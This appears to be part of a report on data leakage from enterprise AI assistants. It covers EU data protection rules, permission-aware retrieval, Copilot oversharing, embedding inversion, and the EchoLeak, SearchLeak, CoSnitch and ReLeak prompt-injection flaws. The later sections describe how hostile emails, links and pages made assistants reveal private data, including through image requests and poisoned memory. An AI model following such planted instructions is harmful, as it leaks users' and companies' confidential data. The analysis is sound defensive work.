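European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have an interest in arguing that a trained model contains no personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. It told authorities to decide case by case.

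Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and also very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It can look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether the developer used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted tests for membership inference, extraction and the reproduction of training text.

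A red team's report on memorisation can therefore help decide whether the law applies to a model. A developer that never tested its model can't rely on the absence of known leaks, and if its documents don't show that it took effective measures, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The opinion sets no numerical threshold, and the studies above show how hard it would be to choose one. Suppose a developer tests 50,000 random training records and extracts none. By the rule of three, applied earlier to the browser tests, up to 0.006% of records could still be extractable. That is 6,000 records in a training set of 100 million, possibly including the most sensitive ones. Reporting only a low average would also have hidden the few books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised in full. A convincing test would concentrate on records that are repeated,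 sensitive or both, use the strongest known attacks, and state how many attempts it made.

Courts are considering the same evidence in copyright cases. According to Ahmed and colleagues, judges in two American cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could output substantial copies of their work. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues published. Copyright and data protection raise separate legal issues, so a ruling that a model's weights contain song lyrics doesn't settle whether they contain personal data. But in both areas, a successful extraction makes it very difficult to argue that the model retains only general patterns.

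The opinion also allows the answer to depend on how the developer makes the model available. A model that only employees can use is exposed to fewer people and fewer methods of attack than a public one. If the company published the weights of its fine-tuned email model, anyone could try to extract salaries from them as many times as they liked, and the company couldn't withdraw the copies people had downloaded when somebody found a better method.

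## Company documents, search and employee permissions

A company can keep its salary list out of the model's training data and still let payroll staff ask the assistant about it through a document search. This protects the list only if the search software checks who is asking at the right moment and the company has set its permissions correctly.

### From a file to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document into passages and computes an embedding for each one. Here an embedding is a single list of numbers for a whole passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an employee asks a question, the software embeds the question too and compares it with the stored passages, usually by the angle between the two lists:

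similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

In this formula, q is the question's embedding, d is the passage's embedding, q · d is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The software adds the few passages with the highest similarity to the model's input, along with the question. The model then writes an answer or a summary from this input.

| Step | What the software does | Where permissions matter |
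|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Cuts a file into passages | A passage loses the file's access list unless the software copies the list across |
| Indexing | Stores each passage's embedding | The index can hold old permissions after someone changes the file's |
| Searching | Finds the passages closest to the question | The software can skip whatever the employee may not open, but skips nothing if it searches with an administrator's rights |
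| Passing to the model | Adds the passages to the input | Ordinary code has its last chance to remove a passage |
| Summarising | The model writes one text from several passages | A sentence can mix an open file with a restricted one, and carries no access list |
| Saving | Keeps the answer in a chat history, log or memory | The copy has its own permissions, which may be wider than the file's |

Many systems have more steps. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter that turns one question into several, a reranker that reorders the results, and a summariser that condenses the passages before the main model reads them. With a summariser, the passages lose their access lists earlier, so the system has to check permissions before summarising.

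Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches an index of all the organisation's text files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and folders. Microsoft states that users see only results they already have access to. Indexing each file once for all users is efficient, but a fault in the permission check during a search could expose files from any department.

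### Checking first or asking the model to withhold

If the software removes the salary list at the search step, no wording of the question can extract it, because the list never enters the model's input. The alternative is to give the model everything and instruct it to withhold what this employee may not know. The model then has to recognise restricted facts in every paraphrase and keep withholding them when someone argues with it. In the formula for a leak, a check before retrieval sets the second factor, whether the model can reach the data, to zero. An instruction to withhold only lowers the third factor, the chance that the model reveals the data.

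Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured how readily models give up passages they have read. They ran six published attacks against retrieval systems built on 14 models and four document collections, one of them the Enron emails. The attacker could only send questions and read the replies, and had 200 questions. Their main score is

leakage = different passages revealed / (number of questions × passages fetched per question)

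On the Enron emails, one attack scored 88.3% when Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers and 6.8% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Another attack scored 64.4% against DeepSeek-V3, so a company that tested that model with only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

For any one attack, the questions fetched a similar range of passages whichever model wrote the answers, but the models differed in how often they repeated those passages. Leakage was roughly the range fetched, as a share of the possible maximum, multiplied by the share of questions that triggered a leak. With GPT-5.1, for example, the most successful attack on the Enron emails fetched 85.7% of the maximum, and 99.0% of its questions triggered a leak. The product is 84.8%, close to the measured 83.2%.

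Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, and changes that kept answers closer to the source documents could also increase leakage. An upgrade that improves the email assistant's answers may therefore make it easier to steal data through the assistant, so the company should repeat its leak tests after the upgrade.

Because 200 questions can fetch only part of the email archive, the 88.3% isn't a share of the whole archive. The tests also didn't vary access rights between users. In a system that checks permissions at the search step, the same attacks could collect only what the attacker's account is allowed to open.

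*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model withholds restricted information when told to. The test used about 16,000 healthcare documents and four staff roles, each with four permission levels that determined which fields a person could see. The model received the restricted fields along with the permitted ones. With no rules, it disclosed something restricted in about 97% of cases. With the rules written into the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still did so in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2%.

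The rules also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score for giving the permitted facts correctly from 77% to 54%, so the company would have lost legitimate answers while much of the leakage continued. Both models are small and old by current standards, and a newer one would probably obey the rules more often. But the tests on retrieval systems suggest that a model that follows the company's instructions more faithfully may also follow an attacker's more faithfully.

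Sometimes checking permissions for whole files isn't enough. A manager may be entitled to see the dates in an employee's medical letter but not the diagnosis. The company can store the dates in a separate record that managers may open, so the system can check permissions before retrieving anything. If the company can't separate the two, it has to rely on the model to withhold the diagnosis.

### Oversharing in Microsoft 365 Copilot

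A correct permission check still gives the wrong result when the permissions are too broad. In a TikTok comedy sketch from 1 December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file with "Don't Share" in its name and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published by Fortune, reports that security researchers are already seeing the kind of exposure shown in the sketch.

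Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, told Fortune that AI agents had in "many cases" revealed material information to employees who should not have had access to it. That phrase doesn't show how common the problem is. Zenity, which raised $125 million in August, sells software that monitors companies' AI agents, so Bargury has a commercial interest in the problem. Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, made the sketch as a joke and was not describing an incident.

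Microsoft's own guidance supports the warning. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks that organisations meet when they deploy Copilot, and its *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls it the single largest data security risk. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it sells both Copilot and tools for cleaning up permissions, and the explanation places the fault in customers' folders instead of in its assistant. Still, the explanation fits how the product works, because Copilot searches only with the permissions of the person asking.

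Those permissions often give employees access to far more than anyone intended. Microsoft's example is a site of sensitive human resources documents that somebody has shared with "Everyone except external users". Nobody may have noticed when employees had to click through folders to find the site, but Copilot brings up the documents as soon as someone asks a question that matches them. Company-wide sharing links cause the same problem, because when an employee creates one, the file automatically becomes available to Copilot, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026).

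According to Bargury, companies built their permission systems for people and assumed that enough friction would deter the overly curious. An employee might once have needed many hours to find the restructuring plan and would probably have given up, but an agent can keep searching after dead ends. Copilot therefore leaves formal permissions unchanged but removes an unwritten protection that companies had relied on. It gives the same help to an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

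### Why a more reluctant assistant doesn't help

Overly broad permissions can lead an assistant to disclose files improperly. Suppose an employee should be able to read 20 sensitive files but can read 200, and the assistant reveals 90% of the readable files when asked. If the employee asks about all 200, the assistant gives 18 legitimate answers and makes 162 improper disclosures, which is 90% of the 180 files the employee should not be able to read.

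The company could make the assistant half as likely to reveal sensitive files, or it could cut the number of files the employee can read to 25, including the 20 legitimate ones.

| | Readable files | Share revealed | Legitimate answers | Improper disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 90% | 18 | 162 |
| Assistant half as willing | 200 | 45% | 9 | 81 |
| Permissions reduced | 25 | 90% | 18 | 4.5 |

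Halving the assistant's willingness to answer leaves 81 improper disclosures and halves the legitimate answers. Reducing permissions leaves an average of 4.5 improper disclosures and keeps all 18 legitimate answers, even though the clean-up misses five files.

In general, if R is the number of readable files, E the number the employee is entitled to, and w the share that the assistant reveals, then

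improper disclosures = w × (R − E)

legitimate answers = w × E

The ratio of improper disclosures to legitimate answers is (R − E) / E. It doesn't depend on w, the assistant's general willingness, so changing w can't alter the starting ratio of nine to one. Reducing the permissions lowers the ratio to one improper disclosure for every four legitimate answers.

The example's assumption that the assistant treats both kinds of file alike is reasonable, because the permission system marks all 200 as open to this employee. A more capable model might withhold a file because of a name like the one in Brenda's case, but that would be a guess about what the file's owner wanted, and most overshared files have no such hint.

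### Cleaning up the permissions

Microsoft recommends that administrators start with the settings that let files be shared too widely. They can change the default sharing link from the whole organisation to specific people, and hide the "Everyone except external users" option so that staff can't choose it by accident. Every site should have a valid owner, preferably at least two, because only someone who knows the content can tell whether wide access to it is a mistake. Administrators can then run reports on which sites are open to the most people and ask the owners to review them.

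The reviews take time, and Microsoft offers two temporary measures that are easy to confuse. Restricted Access Control limits a site to a named group, so nobody else can open it by any route. Restricted Content Discovery keeps the site out of Copilot and the organisation-wide search, which makes its files harder to find again but leaves everyone's permissions uncorrected. An employee who has a link to the salary list can still open it, and payroll staff entitled to see it can no longer ask Copilot about it.

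Hiding a site may also not work immediately. EPC Group, a consultancy, warns that the change can take over a week to reach Copilot on sites with more than 500,000 items. Testers should therefore ask Copilot about a planted file after the change, rather than assume the new setting has taken effect.

Office 365 for IT Pros advises restricting access early in a deployment to gain time for the slower work. That seems right, since an overshared site can leak data on the first day. Microsoft expects oversharing to return as employees create files, join groups and send links, and recommends repeated assessments.

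The content Copilot searches can also change. In a notice updated in May, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot would start drawing on content from private communities and private events late that month. Existing permissions and labels still apply, but the change is on by default and customers can't turn it off. A company that tested Copilot in April would have no results for that material, even if it had changed none of its own settings since.

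### The labelling error of February 2026

As a second check, companies can label documents and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that controls what software may do with sensitive content. Under such a policy, Copilot should not process any email or file marked confidential, even for an employee who has permission to open it.

In early 2026 the policy failed for some emails. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reconstructs what happened from Microsoft's service notices. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix to its servers on 10 February.

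Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is a fair point, because users had written the emails themselves. Under the four conditions for a leak, the error counts as one only if the summary then went to someone else. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is harder to accept because the policy was meant to keep such emails away from Copilot and failed to do so for two folders.

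The company may have had good reasons to apply its policy to authors as well. An employee who asks for a summary of the week's work and pastes it into a report may not notice that one sentence comes from a confidential draft, and that sentence then appears in the report without its confidentiality label.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the policy after the repair by sending a confidential email about an imaginary project and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. According to the site, Sent Items is easy to test this way, which raises the question of how Microsoft tests its software before release. A red team can run the same test at its own company by putting a labelled message in every folder, including drafts, archives and shared mailboxes, and repeating the questions after each update.

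### Several people in one conversation

Copilot checks a file only against the permissions of the person who asks, but the answer often reaches other people. For example, if a manager asks the email assistant to draft a reply to a supplier, the assistant could draw on a company budget that the manager is allowed to open but the supplier is not. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Microsoft, argue in *Position* that the system should check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives the model any document.

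For the reply to the supplier, the assistant would retrieve only what both the manager and the supplier may read. If someone else receives a copy, that person's rights count too. In a shared document, the system would check everyone who can read the document, not only the person who asks for help with a paragraph. In symbols, if A(u) is the set of files that person u may open, the model may use only

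A(u₁) ∩ A(u₂) ∩ … ∩ A(uₙ)

which is the set of files that all n people may open. Adding a participant can leave this set as it is or shrink it, but never enlarge it.

For an outside supplier, the set may contain little more than earlier emails between the two companies, so the assistant would write safe but rather uninformed replies. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when a person reviews each draft, because the manager can explicitly consent to using a restricted file. If the assistant sends mail without review, it has to leave the file out.

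They think reviewing the finished draft is not enough. In their main example, a hostile email makes the assistant hide a confidential revenue figure in an innocent-looking detail of the reply, and the manager approves the reply without noticing. A filter that looks for revenue figures would also miss it. Asking for the manager's consent before retrieval is better because the manager then has to decide whether the supplier should learn something from the file, instead of searching the draft for traces of it.

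### Who may use a fine-tuned model

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuned models. If a company trains a model on a set of internal documents, only people allowed to open every document in the set may use the model. They don't rely on tests for memorised text, because a model can disclose a policy without repeating any sentence of it.

Taken literally, the rule could leave a model with no users, because a company that trained on all its files might have no one entitled to read all of them. The company therefore has to choose the documents and the users together. Bhatt and colleagues link each person to every document that person may open, then look for a biclique, which is a group of people and a set of documents in which every person is linked to every document. Including more people usually means using fewer documents, and vice versa.

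Suppose all 1,000 employees of a company may open the same 500 documents, 200 engineers may open 5,000, and 20 people in human resources may open 8,000. Multiplying people by documents gives 500,000 connections for the company-wide model, 1,000,000 for the engineers' model and 160,000 for the human resources model. A company that wanted the most connections would train the engineers' model, and the other 800 employees would have to use something else.

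The time needed to find the best combination can grow exponentially with the size of the company, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each existing access list, they find all the documents that everyone on it may open, then add to the list anyone else who may open all of those documents. This works well where a few groups control most files. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, which companies use to fine-tune models on their own data.

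The guarantee depends on the access lists being correct. If a folder of medical letters is open to all staff by mistake, the method will allow the letters to be used to train a company-wide model. Bhatt and colleagues leave incorrect and changing permissions to future work. When permissions are tightened, a search system can apply the new restriction to the next question, but the company would have to retrain a fine-tuned model or withdraw it from everyone who had lost access.

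### Models that learn to respect permissions

Two methods from 2026 are designed to make the model itself enforce permissions. They would let one model serve people with different access rights, and could separate permitted from restricted facts within a single document. Both use the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes and generates text. This activity forms distinguishable groups when the same question comes with different permissions.

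Sun and colleagues trained a small set of additional parameters for each permission level and left the model's weights unchanged. The additional parameters came to about 0.002% of the model's size. On the healthcare documents, the better of their two versions reduced the leakage rate to 0.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, and still gave most of the permitted facts. The other version's leakage rates were 0.1% and 11.0%, respectively.

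They also attacked Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that tried to override the rules or claimed a more privileged role. Leakage rose to 14.0% with the rules in the system prompt, compared with 1.0% for the better version of their method.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid training altogether. From a small sample of questions they calculate the average internal activity for each class of permission, which they call an anchor. While the model processes a question, their software measures how far its activity is from the user's anchor. It does nothing if the distance is small and refuses to answer if it is very large. In between, it changes the activity h to

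h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ (c_j − h)

where c_p is the anchor for the user's own permission, the c_j are the anchors for permissions the user lacks, and α and β set the strength of the two effects. The first addition pulls the activity towards what the user may know, and the second pushes it away from the rest.

They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11,000 questions about five departments. The table gives the range across the models.

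| | Rate of restricted terms | Success of attackers who claimed another role |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.5–4.7% | 89–92% |
| Access rules in the prompt | 1.8–3.3% | 28–31% |
| Steering with anchors | 0.5–0.9% | 8–10% |

The first column counts how often terms reserved for other departments appear in the answers. Its figures are low even for the plain prompt, but one salary in a long reply would hardly affect them. The second column better shows what a dishonest employee could achieve, and by that measure the anchors still failed in about one in eleven attempts. They also made answers 10% to 25% slower.

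Bhatt and colleagues reject defences of this kind as the main protection because they work only with some probability. Even at the 1.0% rate that Sun and colleagues measured under attack, an employee who keeps trying may eventually succeed. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present their method as an addition to access control, not a replacement.

A sensible arrangement would use the strict check to decide which files the model may read, and use steering only to protect restricted facts inside permitted files. Neither fixes oversharing, because both rely on the company's existing permissions. In the imaginary case of Brenda, whose account could open the restructuring plan, both would have allowed the answer.

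### Recovering text from the search index

In 2023, Morris and colleagues showed that text can be recovered from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Some companies store embeddings instead of text in the belief that this is impossible. The researchers' method, vec2text, uses one model to generate a candidate text from the embedding and another to correct it by comparing the candidate's embedding with the real one. With its best settings, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

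*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the same method to two commercial embedding services and an older open model. It used 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a sentence giving someone's name and salary. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
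|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The health texts were requests to a chatbot, such as questions about symptoms, not medical records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. The table shows that a thief who had only the embeddings could read some of the texts in full. It doesn't show which service is safest or how many salaries an attacker would get, because Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once and didn't measure whether names and numbers survived in the inexact reconstructions. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which is well within the means of a small group.

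*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) tests an attack in a setting closer to a company's, using embeddings of the Enron emails. The attack recovered sensitive information, with a leakage rate above 80% for every embedding model tested. Vec2text needs millions of examples for each embedding service, but this method doesn't need a new attack model for each one. A company therefore gains little protection by keeping its choice of service secret.

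The usual defence is to add random noise to the embeddings, which makes the text harder to recover. Noise makes vec2text less effective, but the 2025 method was designed partly to overcome that weakness. Noise can also make the search less accurate, because the search relies on the same numbers. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies every embedding by a secret number, and explains why it fails. If the secret number s is positive and e is the embedding, then

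(s × e) / |s × e| = e / |e|

so dividing by the length removes s, and the attacker can continue as before.

Access controls are more dependable because an attacker has to obtain the embeddings first. *ALGEN* (2025) lists three ways this can happen: a user collects too many through a programming interface, an AI agent has a compromised connection to the database, or an insider configures the database wrongly. The third is a form of oversharing. An engineer who maintains the email assistant's search may have no right to open the human resources folder, yet have full access to its embeddings because they look like meaningless numbers.

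The index therefore needs the same access rights and deletion dates as the documents. If the company deletes a medical letter but leaves its embeddings in the index or a backup, it may still have a readable copy.

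## Hostile instructions in emails, web pages and files

Indirect prompt injection may let an outsider who can't open the salary list or the search index make an employee's assistant read them. For example, the outsider could email someone in payroll a message containing instructions for the assistant. When that person later asks the assistant about pay, the search may return the email along with passages from company files. If the model follows the outsider's instructions, it may put a salary into something that leaves the company.

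### Three conditions for theft

This theft is possible only if the assistant reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, as the table shows for the email assistant.

| Condition removed | Change to the assistant | What a hostile email could still do |
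|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads only mail written by colleagues | Nothing, unless the attacker controls a colleague's account or a colleague copies the text into a message |
| Access to private data | It answers only from published product information | Send out text that was public anyway |
| A way to send information out | It shows plain text to the employee and cannot send mail, load images or fetch web pages | Mislead the employee, or damage files if the assistant can change them |

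In the formula for a leak, the first two factors depend on access to private data. Untrusted content raises the third, which is the chance that the model reveals the data. The route by which data can leave the system determines the fourth.

Designers easily overlook ways for data to leak. Willison considers the possibilities almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. A web address can contain text, so whoever runs the server at that address can read any data the assistant puts in it. A company that switches off outgoing mail but lets the chat window load images from outside servers can therefore still leak data.

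A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could then publish what it had read by proposing a change to a public project. Someone who connected only this tool to an assistant might not have noticed that they had combined all three conditions.

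### EchoLeak

On 11 June 2025, the security company Aim Security reported a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address. The victim didn't have to open it or click on anything, only use Copilot as usual.

The attack could take anything in the model's input at that point, including the whole conversation so far, the names of the user and the organisation, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The leak would have been more serious if the employee had been asking Copilot about sensitive subjects such as salaries.

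The attack got past several protections that Copilot already had and that Ravia counts as best practice, including classifiers meant to stop planted instructions before they reached the model. Ravia points out that good collections of real prompt injections for training such classifiers are scarce, while hostile text can be in any language or tone and on any subject.

Ravia therefore suggests looking for what the team calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. A defence based on this idea would check whether an outsider's email was directing the use of internal files, regardless of the email's wording. The idea is sensible, but Aim sells a product based on it, and Ravia gives no figures for how well it works.

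According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, Aim found and reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it before publication. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything.

### SearchLeak

A year later, on 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in the enterprise search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack described in *SearchLeak* (2026) required the victim to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained the attacker's instructions, and Copilot carried them out as though the victim had typed them.

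Those instructions could start a new search, so the attacker didn't have to wait for the employee to ask about something valuable. The search could reach emails, meeting details and any SharePoint or OneDrive file the employee could open. Varonis mentions files with salary information and acquisition plans, and emails with security codes and password reset links. A stolen reset link may let the attacker take over another account and get data that Copilot can't read.

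SearchLeak doesn't quite fit the usual definition of indirect prompt injection because the hostile text arrived as the user's own request, not in a document that Copilot fetched. Training a model to treat fetched emails as untrusted would do little against this, since the model is supposed to follow its user's instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 has a related weakness with text that users paste into their prompts. Testers who plant hostile text only in mailboxes and folders would miss both problems.

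Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, before Varonis published it. Varonis mentions no misuse. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although The Next Web gives it a score of 6.5 on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. CVSS scores are lower when the victim has to do something, which may explain part of the difference. For a company whose employees click on links all day, the practical difference is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

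### CoSnitch

Varonis published another one-click flaw, CoSnitch, on 18 August 2026. UNU's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* explains that it affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw still matters to employers if staff connect accounts containing work documents to a personal assistant, where the company's Microsoft 365 settings may not apply.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot that required the user to click one link. The attacker's instructions ran as soon as the page opened and kept running even if the user closed it. They could reach the user's chat history and any connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text.

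CoSnitch also included an indirect injection in the strict sense. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, the page could cause Copilot to store the attacker's instructions in its memory. The instructions then applied to every later conversation until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password or used another device.

With a memory like this, the three conditions don't have to be present at the same time. An employee could ask the assistant to summarise a hostile page on Monday, with no private data in the conversation, and ask about salaries in a new conversation on Thursday. The memory would carry the attacker's instructions into the second conversation. A company that keeps untrusted content and private data in separate conversations therefore has to keep the memories separate too.

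Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on the day of publication. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* confirms that the fix took about eight months and that Microsoft applied it on its own servers. According to UNU, neither Varonis nor Microsoft had evidence of misuse.

### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim. On 3 December 2026, it published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). As with EchoLeak, a hostile email could sit unread in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question.

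Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how each attack could leak confidential data by a different route, through images in Copilot's answers, files it created or code it ran. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot could read work emails, chats and files. It also notes that Microsoft's documentation described the code environment as unable to send traffic out, and that this block failed. A company that relied on the documentation would have wrongly ruled out that route. Testers can check such a claim by trying to contact their own server from inside the environment.

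Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Cato knows of no misuse of the flaws.

### The four cases side by side

| Flaw and product | Found by | What the victim had to do | Data in reach | Fixed | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Security | Use Copilot as usual | Anything in the model's input, including emails, chats and files it had fetched | By 11 June 2025 | None |
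| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Varonis | Click a link | Emails, meetings and files open to the user | Early June 2026 | Varonis mentions none |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Varonis | Click a link, or have Copilot summarise a hostile page | Connected mail, files and calendar, and chat history | 18 August 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Use Copilot as usual | Work emails, chats and files | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None |

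Aim, Cato and Varonis all sell security products, so they benefit when a flaw sounds alarming. But Microsoft fixed all of these flaws, which leaves little doubt that they were real.

The claim of "no known misuse" is harder to assess. Varonis says the requests carrying stolen data in CoSnitch looked like ordinary page visits by Copilot, and the change to its memory left nothing that security software would flag. A customer could easily have lost data without noticing. Microsoft runs the servers and can search records that customers don't have, so its statements are stronger evidence. On EchoLeak, Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, which is a stronger claim than having found no evidence that any were.

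### What Microsoft can fix

Microsoft controls the filters, the choice of model and the routes by which data can leave. Willison observes that vendors have fixed most flaws of this kind promptly, usually by blocking the route the data would take. This is often the quickest fix because ordinary code can enforce it. For example, code can block images from unknown servers regardless of what an email says.

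The repair blocks only the routes someone has found for data to leave. Faisal points out that Copilot's new abilities to show images, write files and run code each added another route. ReLeak needed separate repairs over two months. A vendor could find some of these routes earlier than outside researchers do if it checked every new feature for outgoing requests before release.

Filters instead scan the untrusted content for hostile text. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can send as many emails as they like. If a filter had a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 differently worded emails, and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one getting through. The model might still ignore an email that gets through, so a filter is worth having as one layer among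 several.

Only a model's developer can train it to resist planted instructions, and the developer may not be the company that sells the assistant. According to Ravia, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak. Microsoft could choose the model and add safeguards around it, but it relied on OpenAI to make the model itself resistant.

### What customers control

As far as Ravia's team knew, customers couldn't have prevented the EchoLeak attack by changing administrator settings or employees' behaviour. But customers do decide how much an attacker can reach, by controlling mail and file access, labels and connected tools.

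Access controls and confidentiality labels both keep data out of the model's input. If a payroll employee's assistant has no right to open the acquisition plans, a hostile email can't get it to reveal them. A label can have the same effect, but Copilot failed to enforce labels in two mail folders in early 2026, which is a reason not to rely on labels alone for the most sensitive files.

Connected tools can give an AI assistant access to private data, expose it to untrusted content or let it send data out. Varonis advises companies to review which applications staff have connected to Copilot and to disconnect those they don't need. The review should cover what each tool can send as well as what it can read. Willison warns that suppliers can't protect users who combine their tools with those of other suppliers. For example, the maker of a calendar tool doesn't know that the same assistant can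 also open the salary list.

These measures have to be in place before anyone publishes a flaw. Aim reported EchoLeak up to five months before the flaw became public. The last ReLeak repair came 87 to 109 days after Cato's report, depending on when in the reporting period Cato sent it. During those months customers had no patch to install and no public warning.

A company that builds its own email assistant has more choices than a Copilot customer. It can let the assistant read outside mail in one mode and internal files in another, with no shared memory between them. It can also display answers as plain text and have the employee approve each outgoing message. These restrictions make the assistant less convenient, especially when a reply to a customer requires internal information. They are easiest to justify for payroll, legal and executive mailboxes, where a single leak would do the most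 harm.

### Why permissions don't stop the injection

When Copilot opens a file, the software checks whether the employee may read it. In an attack like EchoLeak, the employee has permission, so the check correctly allows access even though the instruction to use the file came from a stranger. Ravia compares this to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to open protected files on its behalf.

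According to Varonis, Copilot acts with the user's full permissions in SearchLeak, so the attacker in effect inherits the victim's access without logging in. This includes any excess permissions, such as access to overshared files that an employee may never look for but an attacker has good reason to seek.

Excess permissions also let an attacker reach a file through more people. Suppose an attacker emails every employee, and each email has an independent 0.5% chance of taking control of the recipient's assistant. If only 12 payroll staff can open the salary list, the chance that the attacker controls at least one assistant with access to it is 5.8%. If a careless sharing link has opened the list to all 1,000 employees, the same attack on the same assistants raises that chance to 99.3%.

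As with any mass email, the outcomes are unlikely to be independent. If the email works on everyone or on no one, the chance is 0.5% with either set of permissions. Even then, restricting the list would help against an attacker who has only a few employees' addresses, because at least one would have to belong to someone in payroll.

Cleaning up permissions can't remove everyone's access, because someone in payroll has to open the salary list. It also doesn't protect an employee's own mailbox, which the assistant is allowed to read. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, an assistant uses only what everyone involved is allowed to read. This could help if the rule counted the author of each fetched email as a participant. Outsiders are allowed to open almost none of the company's files, so once an outsider's email was in the model's input, the assistant couldn't use the salary list. But the rule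 would also make it harder for the assistant to help with honest outsiders' emails, because recipients often need internal files to answer them.

### Recurring flaws and falling success rates

The Copilot flaws may keep returning because of a weakness in how language models treat text. According to Faisal, Cato traces ReLeak to Copilot's inability to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and says that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

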